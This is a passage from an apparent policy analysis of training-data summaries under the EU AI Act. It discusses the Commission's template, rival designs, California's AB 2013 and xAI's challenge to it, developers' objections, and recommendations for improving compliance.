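More detailed designs were available. Open Future, a European think tank, had published one with Mozilla, which Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* recommended to other developers for its specific questions about each dataset. A task force of the French culture ministry also drew up a template for France to propose to the EU, as CSPLA (2024) describes. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the think tank complains that the Commission's version accepts broad ranges where its own would have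 required precise figures. (Mozilla thus helped design a rival template before it funded the study of how developers complete the official one.)

The Commission answers that the Act requires only a summary, which should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed". This position is legally sound, since a list of every article and picture would go beyond a summary. But it does not explain why answering a rights holder's question about an unlisted domain should be voluntary. A developer already has the complete list of its domains, because it has to rank them all to find the top 10%.

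Requiring developers to answer would solve much of the newspaper's problem without making the whole list public. The newspaper could prove that it owns its domain by placing a file on the website, and the developer would then have to say whether the domain is on the list. A competitor could not reconstruct the list this way, because it would have to own every domain it asked about. The illustrator whose work is on someone else's platform would benefit less.

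Developers' objections are clearest in the dispute over a similar Californian law, AB 2013, which has required summaries of training data since January 2026. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces both laws partly to academics who had called for "nutrition facts" for AI. xAI sued to block the Californian law, arguing that it violates the US Constitution by forcing the company to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). Yet xAI has published summaries for at least two of its Grok models under the EU's rules, which suggests that it can accept disclosure at this level of detail.

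Open Future (2024) accepts that developers have trade secrets but argues that these can't be a blanket excuse when the public has legitimate reasons to know. The Commission's template already protects the most valuable ones, such as the data mixture and filters. The list of domains is the hardest part to settle. A rival could use 200,000 domain names to plan its own crawl, but the largest sites are mostly well known, and the rival would still have to work out which pages were worth keeping.

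Developers also complain about the work of preparing summaries. The law firm Goodwin (2025) points out that they may not know the origin or licence of material in scraped collections, or in models that others trained. This is a serious difficulty for older models, for which the Commission allows justified gaps, but the complaint is less convincing for new ones. A "large" dataset must exceed 3% of the total, so a developer can have at most 33 of them for each kind of material. Blankvoort and colleagues add that small organisations have already published good summaries.

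### Improving the summaries

Most of the advice in the AI Accountability Lab's *Recommendations* would take developers little effort to implement. *Recommendations* advises them to follow the template exactly and use its official title, link to the summary from the model's main page, and keep earlier versions available. It also advises them to state when a question doesn't apply instead of leaving it blank, and to put the required information in the summary itself, because readers may not find it in a linked technical paper.

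The lab recommends that the AI Office provide fuller instructions for each field and test the template with its intended users. The section on user data could include information required by data protection law, such as the purpose and legal basis for using the data. The lab also wants developers to state clearly whether a summary covers a new model or a modified one, and to link to the original model's summary.

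OpenAI wrote that its disclosures for GPT-6 Astra apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission's rules allow one summary to cover several versions only if the content is identical for each and the summary names them. By early December the lab's tracker did not list GPT-6.2 among either the published or the missing summaries. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* had warned of a related problem, that developers might present new models as updates of old ones to delay their first summary until 2027.

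The lab's most useful proposal is a central website for all the summaries, with an online form for completing them. Maynard found summaries as PDFs, as a text file and, for SmolLM3, inside an interactive page whose source code he had to search for the answers. A central website would spare rights holders this searching and make missing summaries obvious. The Commission has already said it aims to offer the template as an online form.

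A better website would not make the answers more specific, but the AI Office can enforce the most important requirement, the list of domains, without changing the template. An official can see that a summary gives types of website instead of domains without access to the model or its training data.
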